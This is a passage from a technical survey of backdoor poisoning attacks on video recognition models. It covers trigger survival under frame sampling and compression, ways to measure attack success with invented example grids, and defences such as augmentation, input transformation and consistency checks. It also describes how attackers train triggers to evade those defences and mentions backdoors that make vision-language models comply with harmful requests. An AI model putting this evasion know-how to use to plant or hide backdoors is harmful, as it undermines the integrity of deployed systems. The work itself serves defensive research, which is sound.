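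Li, Chen and Chen consider an attacker who supplies only data but chooses how to compress it. By protecting the trigger during compression, they restored the fine-detail attack to an ASR of 89.34% on the traffic signs. Another round of JPEG compression at the default quality reduced this to 17.87%. A second attack, which they designed around compression, still reached 88.87% after the same recompression and 73.27% at low quality. A trigger prepared for one known codec therefore may not survive a pipeline that compresses the data again, though some triggers do.

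The JPEG result in the table of patch damage comes from video frames, but JPEG compresses each frame separately, so the result doesn't test prediction between frames either. The solid patch survived even very heavy compression, as its coarse shape would suggest. But the rise in ASR from 42.7% to 76.1% when the user supplies a full outline is suspicious, because the attack counts as successful when the model outlines nothing, and a badly compressed picture might cause that without any trigger. The table has no results for compressed frames without the patch, so it can't be used to separate the two causes.

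### Triggers that resemble ordinary damage

Hammoud and colleagues also used motion blur and compression glitches as triggers, because viewers are used to both and might not suspect an attack. The table shows the ASR for an I3D network on their three datasets.

| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 99.92% | 97.52% | 99.22% |
| Compression glitch | 99.87% | 99.22% | 98.51% |

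Both triggers also worked on SlowFast and TSM, with ASRs between 98.97% and 99.76% on UCF-101. These tests used a known pipeline, so they do not show how well the triggers work if the file is changed later.

Another round of compression would probably preserve both the blur and the glitch. Blurred frames have less fine detail for the codec to discard, and a glitch with large misplaced blocks is already a conspicuous part of the picture when the codec processes it. But if the pipeline shrinks a large video or compresses it heavily, every frame loses detail, so blurred frames differ less from normal ones.

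Because these triggers resemble ordinary damage, a shaky camera or a poor connection could activate the backdoor by accident and draw attention to it. On UCF-101, the clean accuracy of the I3D models was 93.97% with the blur backdoor and 94.26% with the glitch backdoor, compared with 93.95% for a clean model, so the blur and compression already present in those videos rarely caused errors. An attacker can rely on this result only if the finished system receives videos of similar quality. To measure the rate of accidental activation, a tester would have to run the model on videos with naturally occurring blur and glitches and count how many it assigned to the target class.

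## Measuring attack success when the pipeline is unknown

None of the experiments so far fixes a trigger in the original videos and then changes the frame sampling between training and use. Such a test needs only ordinary training software, but it requires several pipelines and produces a table of attack success rates (ASRs) instead of one number.

### Setting up the test

The tester adds the trigger to full-length original videos, for both training and testing, and saves them as ordinary video files. The pipeline handles everything after that, including decoding. The files stay the same throughout, so the tester cannot redraw the trigger to suit a particular clip length.

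Before training anything, the tester writes down a set of plausible pipelines and how likely each one is. Published settings are a good starting point. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings of six common models. Five take 8 to 32 frames with strides of 2 to 8, which cover about two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The sixth takes 8 frames with a stride of 32, which covers 7.5 seconds. The pipelines in the set should also differ in crop, frame rate and compression.

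Choosing the test conditions in advance matters because the choice can greatly change the average attack success rate (ASR). *Poison Ink* (2021) compares backdoor attacks on still images and averages each attack's ASR over five conditions. One attack, which uses a faint checkerboard-like pattern, averages 51.15% on a subset of ImageNet, a large image collection. Its ASR is 99.94% on untouched images and 99.92% on mirrored ones, but 53.94% after shrinking, 1.04% after rotation and 0.90% after cropping. Without the untouched and mirrored images, the average would be 18.6%.

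Testing takes much less compute than training, so the set of test pipelines can be larger. Three samplers, three crops and two levels of compression make 18 pipelines. Training one model under each of three pipelines and testing each model under all 18 gives 54 results, three of which have matching training and test pipelines. All 54 are unknown-pipeline tests, because the trigger was in the video file before any pipeline processed it. The test in which Li and colleagues cut 32 frames to 16 would be one of the matched results.

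Each attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with the clean accuracy under the same pipeline. If a change of pipeline lowers the ASR from 95% to 2% and clean accuracy from 90% to 30%, the model's predictions have become worse overall, so the low ASR is weak evidence that the change disabled the backdoor specifically.

The report should give the number of poisoned videos as well as the poisoning rate. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while changing the size of an image dataset, and found no consistent trend in attack success. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which backdoors models by altering images in their training data, 300 poisoned examples worked about as well among three million training examples as among 50,000.

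The testing software should record which frames and which part of the picture it used from each test clip. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the trigger in a failed attack reached the model.

### An invented grid

The following results are invented. The company with the ten sports trains three models on the same 1,000 videos, 50 of them poisoned. Every video has 300 frames. The trigger is a yellow square that appears on frames 41 to 60, 141 to 160 and 241 to 260, in a part of the picture that no crop removes.

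The three pipelines take 32 frames with a stride of 2, 32 frames with a stride of 4, and 16 evenly spaced frames chosen by the midpoint rule. Each test uses one clip from each of the 180 test videos that do not show archery, and the table shows how many of these clips the model labels "archery".

| Training pipeline | Tested with stride 2 | Tested with stride 4 | Tested with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
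| Stride 2 | 150 (83%) | 171 (95%) | 4 (2%) |
| Stride 4 | 149 (83%) | 176 (98%) | 162 (90%) |
| Even spacing | 151 (84%) | 177 (98%) | 178 (99%) |
| *Clips that include the square* | *153* | *180* | *180* |

Clean accuracy is between 87% and 91% in all nine cells, so it gives no hint of the 2%.

A result like this could arise because a clip with a stride of 2 can show the square on up to ten neighbouring frames. Even spacing selects frames 46, 159 and 253, so the square never appears twice in a row. A model that learned to react to a lasting square might ignore three isolated ones, while one that learned from isolated squares could react to both.

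### Mean, lowest and highest ASR

Write $A_{ij}$ for the ASR after training under pipeline $i$ and testing under pipeline $j$, and $w_{ij}$ for the probability of that combination. The mean ASR is

$$\bar{A} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,A_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} = 1$$

A mean ASR has no clear meaning without its weights. With equal weights, the mean in the invented grid is 1,318 out of 1,620, or 81%. The three matched cells average 93%, and the six mismatched ones average 75%. If the company is certain to train with a stride of 2 and equally likely to use a stride of 2 or even spacing afterwards, the mean is 43%.

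The attacker and the company have different worst cases. An attacker who supplies training data but cannot choose the pipeline risks a failed attack, so the attacker's worst case is the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in the table, 2%. *Poison Ink* uses "worst case" in this sense. The company risks a successful attack, so its worst case is the highest ASR among the pipelines it might use, here 99%. A paper that presents an attack as robust should report the lowest ASR, and one that presents a pipeline as safe should report the highest.

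The mean suits an attacker who gets one try, but it can understate the risk to a company whose system accepts many videos. If each triggered video had an independent 2.2% chance of success, as in the weakest cell, at least one of 50 would succeed with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.022)^{50} \approx 0.67$$

Real attempts are not fully independent, and some of the 2.2% may be ordinary mistakes. But a low attack success rate (ASR) offers limited protection when the attacker needs only one success.

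The lowest of the 54 results will also probably be a little below its true value by chance, and the highest a little above. To correct for this, the tester can use half of the test videos to find the lowest and highest cells and the other half to measure them.

### Triggers the model never received

The grid has two quite different kinds of failure. To separate them, the tester calculates the ASR again, using only clips in which the sampler caught at least one triggered frame:

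$$A^{\text{seen}} = \Pr\big(\text{output is } t \;\big|\; y \neq t,\ \text{clip has at least one triggered frame}\big)$$

For the model trained and tested with a stride of 2, the attack succeeds on 150 of the 153 clips that show the square, or 98%, if all the successes come from such clips. Nearly all the failures are then clips that missed the square. When the same model is tested with even spacing, every clip shows the square, but the attack succeeds on only 4 of 180 because the model rarely responds to the trigger.

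With $q$ as the share of clips that contain a triggered frame and $b$ as the share of the remaining clips that the model assigns to the target class anyway,

$$A = q\,A^{\text{seen}} + (1-q)\,b$$

In the stride-2 cell, $0.85 \times 0.98 + 0.15 \times 0$ gives the 83% in the table. If an attack failed because the clip missed the square, another random clip from the same video may well activate the backdoor, but drawing again in the same way probably won't help the attacker if the clip contained the square and the model didn't respond to it.

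A trigger that consists of a change between frames needs a stricter condition than one triggered frame in the clip. For a frozen picture, the clip must include at least two frames from the freeze. For a flicker, it must include a bright and a dark frame, and the tester should also record the flicker's period in the clip. If the trigger is a square on every frame, every clip contains it, so the calculation adds no information.

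It also helps to break $A^{\text{seen}}$ down by the number of triggered frames in the clip. Hammoud and colleagues varied that number from 1 to 32 and showed how much it can matter.

### Sampling error in one cell

Four successes in 180 videos give an ASR of 2.2%, but another 180 videos might have given two or seven. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

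which here runs from 0.1% to 4.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show why this formula is unreliable for small tests. When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, its width shrinks to zero, as if the rate were known exactly. In their simulations with 100 test questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

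They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with $z = 1.96$ is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the weakest cell, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 5.6%. If the attack had failed on all 180 videos, the interval would run from 0% to 2.1%, whereas the usual formula would put both ends at 0%.

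These intervals assume that the test videos are independent. Ten clips from each of 180 videos make 1,800 results, but attacks on clips of the same video tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the 1,800 results would give no more information than 180 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem for exam questions about a shared passage of text, and find that the usual correction for such groups is also unreliable in small tests. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per video.

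Sampling error is small on a full benchmark. UCF-101 has 3,783 test videos in its first standard split, according to *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition* (2022), so an ASR of 97% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Differences between training runs can be much larger.

### Differences between training runs

A confidence interval for one cell applies to only one trained model. If the company retrained with the same settings, the random initial weights and the order of the videos would differ, so the new model might learn the backdoor better or not at all.

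How much an attack's success varies can depend on model size. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the same attack succeeded consistently on large models but only sometimes on small ones.

Suppose the company trains its stride-2 model four more times and tests all five versions with even spacing. The attack succeeds 4, 2, 7, 95 and 3 times out of 180 (these numbers are also invented). The isolated squares work more than half of the time on one model and rarely on the other four.

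Pooling the five runs gives 111 successes out of 900, or 12.3%, with a Wilson interval of 10.3% to 14.6%. None of the five models has an ASR inside that interval, because the calculation treats the 900 results as independent even though they come from only five models. It is better to report all five rates and say that one of the five runs produced a substantial backdoor. The Wilson interval for that proportion is 4% to 62%, so five runs give little information about the next one.

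Repeated training runs should vary more than the model's starting values. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 repeats for each, and found that the choice of training data mattered most. For a backdoor, that choice includes which videos the attacker poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of text models, changed the poisoned examples, the starting values and the training order together with each seed.

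That study also shows how a single run can mislead. In its first tests, ASR appeared to jump from 1.7% to 100% between 10 and 25 poisoned examples. One run per setting cannot distinguish a real threshold from a gradual rise with large differences between runs, so the researchers repeated the tests with more seeds and smaller steps.

Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged results across 100 independent trials for most of their tests, which is rarely practical for video. Five runs under each of three training pipelines would require training 15 models. Evaluating each model under every test pipeline would then add little computation.

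### Three controls

Testing a clean model on triggered videos shows how often the trigger causes the target label without a backdoor. The tester needs a clean model for each training pipeline, because a model trained on evenly spaced frames may make different mistakes from one trained on short runs of consecutive frames.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures, shows why a baseline is needed. One type of backdoor is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. A clean version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, already complied with 35.6% of the test requests. After poisoning with a patch as the trigger, the rate was 26.1% without the patch and 32.3% with it. The patch raised the rate by only about six percentage points, so the 32.3% alone would overstate the backdoor's effect. Even this increase might not come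 from a backdoor, because the paper's table has no result for the clean model on pictures with the patch.

Another control is to test the backdoored model and a clean model on videos with ordinary damage. Some of this damage should resemble the trigger, such as random freezes for a frame-lag trigger. *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition* uses 12 kinds of damage, including motion blur and two forms of compression, and Schiappa and colleagues include freezing. If the backdoored model labels 30% of the damaged videos "archery" and the clean model labels 2% of them that way, ordinary faults can activate the backdoor.

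The remaining control is a random trigger with the same size, strength and duration as the real one. Models differ in how exactly they learn a trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) reports that moving a small square trigger by two or three pixels in test images reduced the ASR from 100% to below 50%. In the video experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, however, waves that the models had never trained on often activated the backdoor.

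For the flashing yellow square, the tester could try a blue square on the same frames and a yellow square on scattered frames. If the blue square works equally well, the model has not learned the colour. If the yellow square works equally well on scattered frames, the model has not learned the timing, and changing the stride is less likely to stop the attack. Several random triggers are better than one, since a single pattern might happen to resemble the real trigger.

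### One clip or an average of ten

The invented grid uses one random clip per video, but many test protocols average the scores of several clips, which can raise or lower the ASR. In the earlier example, three of ten clips contained the square, and "swimming" had the highest average score. With the same probabilities, "archery" would have the highest average score if five or more of the ten clips contained the square.

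Averaging therefore tends to push the ASR toward 100% when the trigger reaches most clips and toward zero when it reaches few. In the stride-2 column of the grid, a random clip includes a flash 85% of the time. Ten evenly spaced clips of a 300-frame video would all include at least one triggered frame, and six of those clips would have ten triggered frames. The ASR for the model trained with a stride of 2 could then rise from 83% to nearly 100%.

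A tester who doesn't know how the finished system combines clips should report the attack success rate (ASR) both for single clips and after averaging across clips. The single-clip ASR is easier to interpret alongside the record of sampled frames, because the full set of averaged clips usually contains at least one triggered frame, even if nine out of ten clips missed the trigger.

### What existing robustness tests lack

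*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced Expectation Over Transformation, a method for averaging over unknown transformations. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model. The researcher chooses a distribution of transformations, such as changes of angle, samples it at random and optimises the average result. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a software wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions in this way.

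Averaging a model's predictions over transformations could be adapted to random crops and clips, but it covers only half of the problem, because the model is already trained and the transformations affect only its input at test time. A backdoor's trigger also goes through a pipeline during training, so the average must cover both stages. The averaged prediction also differs from the mean attack success rate (ASR). If some transformations make the model very confident in "archery" and others leave it confident in "swimming", the averaged prediction gives one answer, while the mean ASR gives the share of successes.

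Li, Zhai and colleagues come closer to what the grid needs. They define the ASR after a transformation $T$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(T) = \Pr\big(f(T(G(x))) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big)$$

where $T$ can be a chain of steps with random settings. This is the right definition for a single cell, but their tests use still images, so $T$ does not include frame sampling.

Video benchmarks include changes to timing. Schiappa and colleagues apply 90 types and levels of damage to four datasets, and 25 of these alter the frame rate, order or continuity. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) runs similar tests on smaller versions of two datasets. Both benchmarks measure how well models recognise actions, and neither uses triggers.

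A model's accuracy on skipped, reversed or shuffled frames is a poor substitute for attack success rate (ASR). Schiappa and colleagues found that models lost little accuracy from these changes on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics. SlowFast kept 93% of its original accuracy on average on Kinetics, but only 48% on Something-Something V2, where many actions become different actions when reversed. A model can recognise archery from almost any frame, but a flickering trigger depends on the exact spacing between frames, so a change of stride could remove the trigger and leave accuracy intact.

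The choice of dataset may also affect the backdoor. Most of the video backdoor experiments described so far use UCF-101 or HMDB-51, where a model has little need to learn timing. A model trained on Something-Something V2 might be more sensitive to a timing trigger and to changes in that timing. Running a grid on both kinds of dataset could test this.

### Common faults in reported results

| Fault | How it shows |
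|---|---|
| The trigger goes in after sampling | The paper describes the trigger in frames of the clip, or adds it to "down-sampled" videos. A trigger on one frame works equally well in short and long videos. |
| One stride only | The paper lists a single sampling setting. It may test several networks, but they all receive the same frames. |
| Target-class videos count towards ASR | A clean model has an ASR close to its accuracy divided by the number of classes. The number of triggered test videos equals the size of the whole test set. |
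| A single training run | Each setting has one figure and no spread. The ASR may jump or fall for no obvious reason as the poisoning rate rises. |

A drop in ASR at a higher poisoning rate is a reason to repeat the experiment before drawing a conclusion. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested one attack on tiny images and got an ASR of 92.2% with 0.3% of the data poisoned but only 30.1% with 5% poisoned. Poisoning more data might really weaken this attack, because it uses weaker triggers in training than in testing, or one of the two models might be unusual.

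Arithmetic can sometimes show whether an ASR counts target-class examples. *Poison Ink* tested 5,000 ImageNet pictures from 100 classes. If the classes are the same size, excluding the target class would leave 4,950. The reported ASR for the checkerboard attack after cropping is 0.90%, which is exactly 45 out of 5,000, while no whole number out of 4,950 rounds to it. The other ASRs in the comparison also fit 5,000. The target class would have 50 pictures, enough to account for all 45 "successes" without any backdoor.

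## Preprocessing as a defence

Preprocessing can weaken a trigger by accident, so a model's owner can also use it deliberately as a defence. Random sampling and cropping during training can keep the model from learning a backdoor, and altering each submitted video can disable a trigger once the model is in use. The owner can also sample one video in several ways and check whether the model's predictions agree.

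No study found so far tests random frame sampling on its own as a defence against video backdoors. Zhao and colleagues come closest. Training augmentation cut their attack's success rate (ASR) from 82.2% to 56.3%, but the augmentation also included cropping and rotation. Most of the other evidence comes from still images.

### Keeping the model from learning the backdoor

Suppose the trigger in the 50 poisoned videos from the ten-sports example is a flicker with a period of two frames, instead of a yellow square. The company randomly picks a stride of 1, 2, 3 or 4 for each training clip. Only strides of 1 and 3 preserve the flicker, so the effective poisoning rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. That may still be enough for the backdoor to work, because one of the networks that Li, Wang and colleagues attacked learned their trigger when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

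Random strides should be more effective against a trigger that looks different at every stride, since the model would rarely receive the same version twice, but they do nothing against a square on every frame. Cropping can remove that square if it is near an edge. Neither measure helps much against a real object in the middle of the scene, such as the delivery rider in *BadDreamer*.

Drawing a random stride takes almost no computation, but it can reduce accuracy because a model that receives clips at many speeds may be worse at distinguishing jogging from sprinting. The size of the drop depends on the dataset, and the company can measure it on videos it trusts.

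Stronger augmentation mixes training examples. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested two such methods on CIFAR-10. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by area. The attacker added a 4 by 4 pixel patch to correctly labelled images of the target class.

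| Training method | ASR, whole class poisoned | Accuracy | ASR, a tenth of the class poisoned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

CutMix works better than mixup because the pasted rectangle can cover the patch or cut it in two, while mixup only makes it fainter. CutMix's nine-point gain in accuracy mostly recovers what the poisoning had removed. When every image of one class has the patch, the model learns the patch instead of the class, and that class is one of ten, so it accounts for about ten points of accuracy. With a tenth of the class poisoned, CutMix gained only one point.

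A backdoor with an ASR of 23% or 36% would still be serious. Borgnia and colleagues did not test dirty-label patches or triggers that cover the whole picture. CutMix would probably do little against a whole-frame flicker in a video, because the pasted rectangle would hide only part of it.

Another defence is to recompress the training files, which takes one pass over the dataset. It works mainly against faint, finely detailed triggers.

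Preprocessing does not repair false labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attacker who changes only the labels and leaves every training image untouched. It gives the example of labelling every picture taken on a cloudy day as the target class, so that cloudy weather becomes the trigger. Compression then has no added pattern to remove. A company that sends its own videos out for labelling is exposed to this attack even if it trusts the videos.

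A company that downloads a new augmentation package to protect itself from a data supplier also has to trust the package's supplier. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) shows that augmentation code can itself plant a backdoor, and recommends inspecting any that comes from outside.

### Removing the trigger from submitted videos

An owner who has only the finished model can use defences that alter the input at test time. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) shrink each test image by four pixels and place it at a random position inside a black border that restores the original size. The trigger becomes smaller and moves, so it no longer matches the one in training. Four pixels is an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so the equivalent for a 224-pixel video frame would be 28 pixels.

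Without a defence, three attacks tested on two networks had attack success rates (ASRs) between 95.6% and 100%. Shrinking and padding the image reduced the ASR to between 1.5% and 4.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Shrinking by only two pixels was much less reliable, with ASRs from 14.9% to 67.1%. Mirroring the image lowered accuracy by less than one point and stopped two of the attacks, but it failed against the third because that attack's trigger is symmetrical.

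The defence adds negligible computation, since the model still makes one prediction per input. The results may not carry over to video models, because pipelines such as SlowFast's already mirror and crop training clips at random. This augmentation makes a backdoor harder to learn, but a model that does learn one has learned the trigger at many sizes and positions. The backdoor is then probably harder to disable, and another shift at test time may change little.

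Preprocessing can fail against whole-image triggers too. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also tested shrinking and padding images by four pixels. This reduced the ASR to 1.5% and 7.5% for a coloured square on two datasets, but left it at 99.5% and 100% for a watermark across the whole image. The average ASR over eight attacks was still 50.2%.

Qiu and colleagues got better results by adapting the model to the defence. They screened 71 image operations and chose six, including three kinds of smoothing filter and several random distortions. They fine-tuned the suspect model for five epochs on clean images altered by all six, then applied three of the six to every test image. The table averages their results for the three attacks they used to choose the operations.

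| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| All six operations on test images only | 55.2% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 82.8% | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then three operations on test images | 84.8% | 9.0% |

Altering only the test images reduces accuracy far more, because the model was not trained on images so distorted. Fine-tuning alone looks adequate on average, but it left the ASR at 100% against the coloured square on a dataset of celebrity faces. Over all eight attacks, the full method reduced the average ASR from 95.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. It also worked on the five attacks that were not used to choose the operations.

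The fine-tuning uses 10,000 clean images, equal to a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set and about 90% of the 11,070 training images in the celebrity face set. An owner with that much trustworthy data could train a clean model on it alone. The method makes more sense for someone who received a large trained model and can't afford to train another.

For video, the owner could change the stride, convert the frame rate or shuffle the frames. A new stride can stop a flicker, and shuffling can destroy a trigger that depends on frame order, but both leave a patch on every frame in place. *FeatureFool* (2025) found the same weakness with adversarial videos, which fool ordinary models. It tested two defences, including frame shuffling, on 100 of these videos, and more than 60% still worked after either defence. The study attributes this to adding the same pattern to every frame. Two older attacks succeeded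 about 40% of the time under the same defences.

### Comparing predictions for one video

A third approach looks for inconsistent predictions across clips of the unaltered video. For example, the company could draw eight random clips from each submitted video and flag the video for a person to check if the predicted labels for at least two clips differ from the most common label.

| Video | Predictions | Clips that disagree | Flagged? |
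|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming, no trigger | 8 swimming | 0 | No |
| Swimming, square on some frames | 5 swimming, 3 archery | 3 | Yes |
| Swimming, square on every frame | 8 archery | 0 | No |
| Triathlon, no trigger | 5 swimming, 3 cycling | 3 | Yes |

The check works only for triggers that reach some clips and miss others. If the backdoor activates in a random clip with probability $p$, and the remaining clips all get the correct label, the chance of a flag is

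$$\sum_{k=2}^{6}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}$$

The check detects a trigger with a probability of 93% when $p$ is one half, 34% when it is 15% or 85%, and 1% when it is 98%. A majority vote would already defeat most triggers with a low $p$. The dangerous triggers have a high $p$, and the check misses most of them.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose 1,000 videos arrive, and ten contain a trigger that activates the backdoor in half of all clips. Another 100 are ordinary videos that switch sports halfway through. The other 890 show one sport throughout, and the model mislabels 5% of the clips from these videos, independently of one another. The check would flag about nine triggered videos, 93 videos that switch sports and 51 with ordinary errors, so staff would have to watch about 153 videos to find nine attacks.

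Requiring three clips to disagree instead of two reduces the ordinary errors from 51 to about five, but leaves only seven triggered videos, along with 71 videos that change sport. No threshold can separate the triggered videos from those that change sport, because a video that is half swimming and half cycling splits the clips in the same way as a video in which the trigger works half of the time.

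A better design compares clips from the same moment. The company could choose four moments in the video and sample each with strides of 2 and 3. Both clips in a pair would show swimming in the first half of the triathlon and cycling in the second, so the model's predictions might differ only for a pair near the change. A flicker with a period of two frames would activate the backdoor at a stride of 3 and usually not at a stride of 2, so the predictions could differ for all four pairs. The model has to be accurate at both strides, which is another reason to vary the stride in training. This comparison would still miss a square on every frame, because the square would appear in both clips.

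Eight clips need eight times as much computation as one. For a system that already averages ten clips, as MMAction2's SlowFast test does, the comparison adds almost no computation.

The best-tested method of this kind compares damaged copies of one image. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at five increasing levels. For each kind, it records the level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if it never does. The method flags an image when the standard deviation of these numbers is above a threshold. A clean image tends to lose its label at similar levels, for example 3, 3, 4 and 3 for four kinds of damage, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. A trigger might be fragile under some kinds and unaffected by others, which could give 1, 6, 6 and 2, with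 a standard deviation of 2.3.

Across seven attacks, five datasets and several networks, a triggered image scored higher than a clean one about 94% of the time. With a threshold of 1 for every attack, the method classified about 79% of images correctly. It needs only the predicted labels and no clean data, so a customer can use it on a model behind an online service.

Applying the method to one clip at a time would avoid the false alarms from changes of action, because every damaged copy shows the same frames. The method needs up to 75 extra predictions per image, so a video with ten test clips would need up to 750. Liu and colleagues also got good results with fewer levels of damage, which would require fewer predictions.

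### Triggers trained to survive the defence

An attacker can prepare for all three uses of preprocessing. Abbasi and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that checks at test time add delay and false alarms, and that triggers built to tolerate transformations can evade them.

Li, Zhai and colleagues showed that an attacker can overcome their own defence. They randomly mirrored, shrank and padded the poisoned images during training, so the model learned many versions of the trigger. When the defender shrank images by four pixels, the attack success rate was between 90.9% and 100%, compared with at most 4.8% for ordinary triggers. The attacker needed to know only the range of likely transformations, not which one the defender would choose for a given image. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing among several defences at random, but this helps only if the attacker hasn't prepared for all of them.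 Qiu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew their method.

The comparison of damaged copies is also vulnerable. Liu and colleagues trained backdoored models to react to damage in the same way with and without the trigger. For a faint trigger tailored to each image, this lowered the chance that a triggered image scored higher than a clean one from 87% to 59% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 50%. The ASR was still 91.7%, and clean accuracy fell by about three points. Evading the check with a plain patch reduced clean accuracy much more, to 51% for the best evasion. On two other datasets, the check still ranked about 91% of pairs correctly against the tailored trigger, so this evasion is not dependable.

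These attackers controlled the training, as a dishonest contractor would. A data supplier can alter only a limited number of videos and has to spread them over many versions of the trigger, and the company's random crops and strides then alter those videos again. The supplier can still choose a trigger that most pipelines do not change, without knowing the defence.

A trigger that survives more processing can be easier to detect. Li, Chen and Chen designed their trigger around compression. It varies how much detail the picture keeps from one area to another, and they tested a coarse and a fine version on images of traffic signs. After another round of low-quality JPEG compression, the coarse version's ASR was about six percentage points higher than the fine one's. A simple detector that looked for each pattern's frequencies was right 86.9% of the time on the coarse version and 71.0% on the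 fine one, compared with 50% for guessing. But the detector has to know the pattern, since one trained on the fine version was right only 60.5% of the time on the coarse one.

### Defences that examine the model or the training data

Several well-known defences do not depend on preprocessing. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign every input to that class, and flags the class if its pattern is unusually small. STRIP blends a submitted video with clean ones and flags it if the prediction stays unusually certain. Activation clustering splits the training videos of a class into two groups by the model's internal responses and treats the smaller group as poisoned if the groups are distinct enough. Fine-pruning removes units that are mostly inactive on clean videos, because a backdoor may rely on them. Attention distillation fine-tunes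 a copy of the model on clean data and trains the original to match the copy's internal responses.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested all five on SlowFast models trained on UCF-101. The table compares their trigger, the faint ripples described earlier, with a white square on every frame. They set STRIP to raise false alarms on 15% of clean videos.

| Defence | What the figures measure | Faint ripples | White square |
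|---|---|---|---|
| None | ASR | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly score, suspicious above 2 | 0.1 | 134.1 |
| STRIP | Triggered videos caught | 25.7% | 93.5% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned training videos caught | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-pruning | ASR afterwards | 86.8% | 61.7% |
| Attention distillation | ASR afterwards | 86.1% | 98.3% |

Neural Cleanse and STRIP work well against the square but badly against the ripples. Neural Cleanse's anomaly score of 0.1 means the target class looked entirely normal. STRIP caught 25.7% of the triggered videos, a small improvement over the 15% expected from flagging 15% of videos at random. Activation clustering found nothing and would have discarded 9% to 10% of the clean videos it examined. Distillation also lowered the ripple model's clean accuracy from 81.0% to 75.4%.

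The Neural Cleanse test was easier than a real search would be. To save computation, Li, Wang and colleagues searched for patterns in only ten of the 101 classes and made sure to include the target class. An owner who does not know the target class would have to search all 101.

Distillation worked against some triggers, reducing the attack success rate to about 2% for a picture-warping trigger and 1% for a fine-detail trigger. But an owner who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect can't tell beforehand whether distillation will help.

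Hammoud and colleagues had slightly more success with activation clustering on UCF-101. It caught about 34% of the videos poisoned with a patch, light and dark bands, or fine detail, but also rejected 13% to 15% of clean videos. If the attacker used a patch, the company with the ten sports would remove 17 of its 50 poisoned videos at these rates and lose about 135 of its 950 clean ones. The remaining 33 poisoned videos could easily be enough for a backdoor. Against frame lag and motion blur, the method caught no poisoned videos and still rejected about 13% of clean ones.

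Hammoud and colleagues found that STRIP could detect their fine-detail trigger, but Li, Wang and colleagues caught only 24.9% of the videos with a similar one. The experiments used different trigger strengths and settings, so a STRIP result for one trigger may not apply to another of the same type. Both groups had poor results with pruning. On Kinetics-Sounds, Hammoud and colleagues removed units until clean accuracy was no better than chance, and the backdoor still worked.

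Newer models have not proved easier to repair. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) reports that none of five defences substantially weakened a backdoor in SAM2, a model that outlines objects. The defences included STRIP, pruning, and ten epochs of fine-tuning on clean data up to 10% the size of the original dataset.

One reason is that most of these methods were designed for still images. When Riaño and colleagues adapted five of them to event-camera recordings, they had to decide where to merge the time steps. That choice largely determined whether a defence could detect a timing trigger, since summing a recording over time can erase the trigger before the defence examines the recording. A defence for ordinary video that inspects frames one by one likewise misses freezes and flickers.

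Neural Cleanse and STRIP miss different triggers than preprocessing does. They detect a solid square, which survives heavy compression, but miss the faint ripples. Recompression might weaken the ripples, but Li, Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding a clean source of sound

Late fusion gives the picture and the sound to separate networks and combines their class scores. Early fusion joins the two networks' internal features and trains one classifier on them. Hammoud and colleagues compared the two on Kinetics-Sounds. They put eight triggers in the picture and left the sound clean.

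| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
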